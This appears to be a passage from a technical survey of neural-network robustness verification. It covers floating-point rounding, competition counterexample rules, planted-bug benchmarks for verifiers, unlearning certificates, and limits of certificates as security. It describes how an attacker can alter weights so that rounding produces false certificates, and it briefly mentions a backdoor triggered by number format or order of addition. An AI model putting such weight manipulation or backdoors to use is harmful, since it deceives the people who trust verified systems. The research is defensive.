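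Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates without manipulating the network. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could barely prove the prediction robust. They then took the image in the perturbation set that was closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until the real program misclassified it. They ran a separate search for each of several CPU and GPU implementations because rounding errors differ between implementations.

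### Including rounding in the proof

Incomplete verifiers underestimate robustness, but their looseness does not always absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code is formally proved correct. The certifier issued false certificates for ordinary networks, but only at radii of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's attacks did not refute the certificate of any test image.

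An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but attacks refuted 24 of these certificates. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, attacks refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total. Murray also describes a 2025 attack in which the machine's number format or order of addition activates the backdoor.

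Murray's own certifier requires the margin between the top class and each rival to satisfy

margin > Lε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic and E bounds the effect of rounding over the whole perturbation set. E must be a separate term because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The table shows the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. The last column uses a tighter E, based on measurements from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment.

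| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

When the certifier accounted for rounding, it lost no certificates with 64-bit arithmetic but could prove nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. It correctly rejected every certificate for the manipulated networks. GPUPoly, an older bound-propagation tool, has a mode that accounts for 32-bit rounding, but it proved almost nothing on four of the five networks tested.

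According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which derives exact bounds for attention, acknowledges that its published certification rates come from ordinary floating-point runs. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up would make the verifier's calculations safe, but would not account for rounding in the network. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem with quantized networks, which do not need floating-point arithmetic. Continental (2026) reports a verifier that handles different orders of operations and can bound backdoors of this kind, but had not published the work as of February.

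### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it hard to decide who is right when one verifier proves a property and another returns a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose the property is that

f(x) = 1.00001 − x

is positive for every x between 0 and 1. This is true, because the minimum is 0.00001. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample, since f is negative there. The organisers would then have to accept both the proof and its refutation.

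The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, they count the counterexample as correct. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, as f does at x = 1, they put the counterexample in a separate class. The tool that submitted it still receives full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that proved the property.

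Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It prevents a tolerance from causing a true property to be judged false, and it does not penalize tools for small numerical differences. Using the same reference software for every check makes the decision reproducible, but that software also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid on one system and invalid on another.

### Errors in verifiers

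A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, but these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that such errors are hard to detect when no other tool can find a counterexample.

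To check verifiers for errors, researchers trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make it robust elsewhere so that attacks would not find these points. They discarded cases in which a stronger attack still found a counterexample. A verifier that returns "proved" for any remaining case must contain an error. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

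*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind that was included in the 2025 competition. Another benchmark, used in 2026, encodes 100 logical formulas as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, and the correct answer for each is known in advance.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times and NeuralSAT 94 times, while α,β-CROWN did so once in more than 3,000 solved cases. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "proved" answer, so that a separate, simpler program could check it and users would not have to trust the verifier. Even when the mathematics is machine-checked, the program that issues certificates may not be. In Murray's work, the proof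 assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof.

### Executable certificates for unlearning

Unlearning guarantees also apply to exact calculations, but an operator releases rounded weights produced by software. ExecCert, developed by Zhao and colleagues, checks these weights before release against a requirement fixed in advance. The requirement can come from the unlearning method, such as a limit on the remaining gradient, or it can limit the distance from a retrained model. If ExecCert cannot prove that the weights meet the requirement, the operator must repair, recompute or withhold them.

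Rounding errors can build up over many deletions. The main version of ExecCert covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The regression weights w solve Hw = B, where H and B summarise the training data. Each deletion subtracts one example's contribution from the stored H and B, which introduces some rounding error.

Suppose the exact equation for the remaining data is 1,000w = 500, so retraining gives w = 0.5. If rounding has changed the stored equation to 1,000w = 499, then w = 0.499 solves it exactly but is 0.2% below the retrained weight. Checking the solution against the stored equation would not reveal this error.

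ExecCert therefore keeps bounds on how far the stored values may have drifted. If P is an approximate inverse of H and ‖I − PH‖ is below 1, then

distance from the retrained weights ≤ ‖P(B − Hw)‖/(1 − ‖I − PH‖).

Here H and B are the exact values, which the program does not have, so it uses its bounds on the drift to compute the largest possible result. In the example, P = 1/1,000, and the exact values would give the true error, 0.001.

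Zhao and colleagues ran a stress test with 32-bit storage and a tolerance of 0.1%. Of 9,000 sets of weights, 7,293 met the tolerance. A check of the stored equation alone approved all 7,293, but it also approved 1,703 sets that did not meet the tolerance. ExecCert approved none of those 1,703, but at the first check it certified only 4,838 of the 7,293 that met the tolerance. With 64-bit storage, all 9,000 sets met the tolerance and ExecCert certified them all.

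They also applied ExecCert to four published unlearning methods. For the Newton-step method of Guo and colleagues, accounting for rounding meant retraining up to four deletion requests earlier, for example at request 273 instead of 277. For CEU, a method for graph data, the released weights typically differed from the retrained ones by 8.9%, far above the 0.1% that Zhao and colleagues had set. This does not refute CEU's own guarantee, which is statistical.

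Some failures come from the number format. In one test, no weights stored in the 16-bit format BF16 could meet the 0.1% tolerance, whereas FP16, also a 16-bit format, was precise enough. The efficient version of ExecCert for repeated deletions works only for a linear layer on top of a frozen network.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not imply security, even when the arithmetic and the software are both sound. They argue that it may amount to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

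A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change, but it does not show that the prediction is correct. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore have a certificate. Suppose a classifier returns A for numbers below 0 and B for numbers above 0. If an attacker moves an input from −0.2 to 0.3, its label changes from A to B, and the new label has a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate would rule out a successful attack only if the operator knew that attackers could not move inputs by 0.3 or more.

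This is a valid objection to treating a certificate as a sign that an input is safe. It does not apply to certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. But certified accuracy is measured over a whole set of inputs, so the operator cannot tell from it which individual predictions are correct.

A certificate also covers only a specified set of perturbations, and attackers need not stay within it. If every colour value in an ImageNet photograph changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of a brightness step. A rotation that a person would hardly notice can lie far outside this region. Certificates can cover other kinds of change, but often only tiny ones. For example, one competition benchmark concerns camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

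Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can avoid searching inside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the certificates. In either case, knowing the radius does not make an attack inside it possible.

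They also argue that developers lack the information to choose a method. Randomized smoothing needs many runs, which can be spread over many processors, while bound propagation needs more memory. Few studies compare these demands directly. A certified radius is also hard to interpret on unfamiliar data, where a radius of 2 might include many other genuine inputs or none.

Users who hear the word "guarantee" may overestimate their protection and neglect other security measures. Cullen and colleagues support this with an analogy to differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, but they give no evidence from users of certified models. They accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but think overconfidence could outweigh it. They also argue that even if only specialists use certificates at present, those specialists need to understand the limits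 and explain them to others. These concerns support describing certificates more carefully rather than abandoning them.

### What certificates offer that testing cannot

Defences that rely on testing have repeatedly failed against new attacks. Cullen and colleagues describe how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, which led attackers to develop multi-step ones. Defensive distillation countered those until attackers defeated it too. A sound certificate avoids this cycle within its perturbation set because it does not depend on the method of attack.

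Testing can miss counterexamples like those that Zhou and colleagues planted in their networks. A buyer who tested one of these networks with attacks would probably conclude that the affected predictions are robust, but a sound verifier could never prove that they are.

Testing can run the deployed program on the deployed hardware, so its results reflect rounding and software errors that a proof may leave out. Murray exposed the false certificates for the manipulated networks by attacking those networks as they actually ran, in 32-bit arithmetic.
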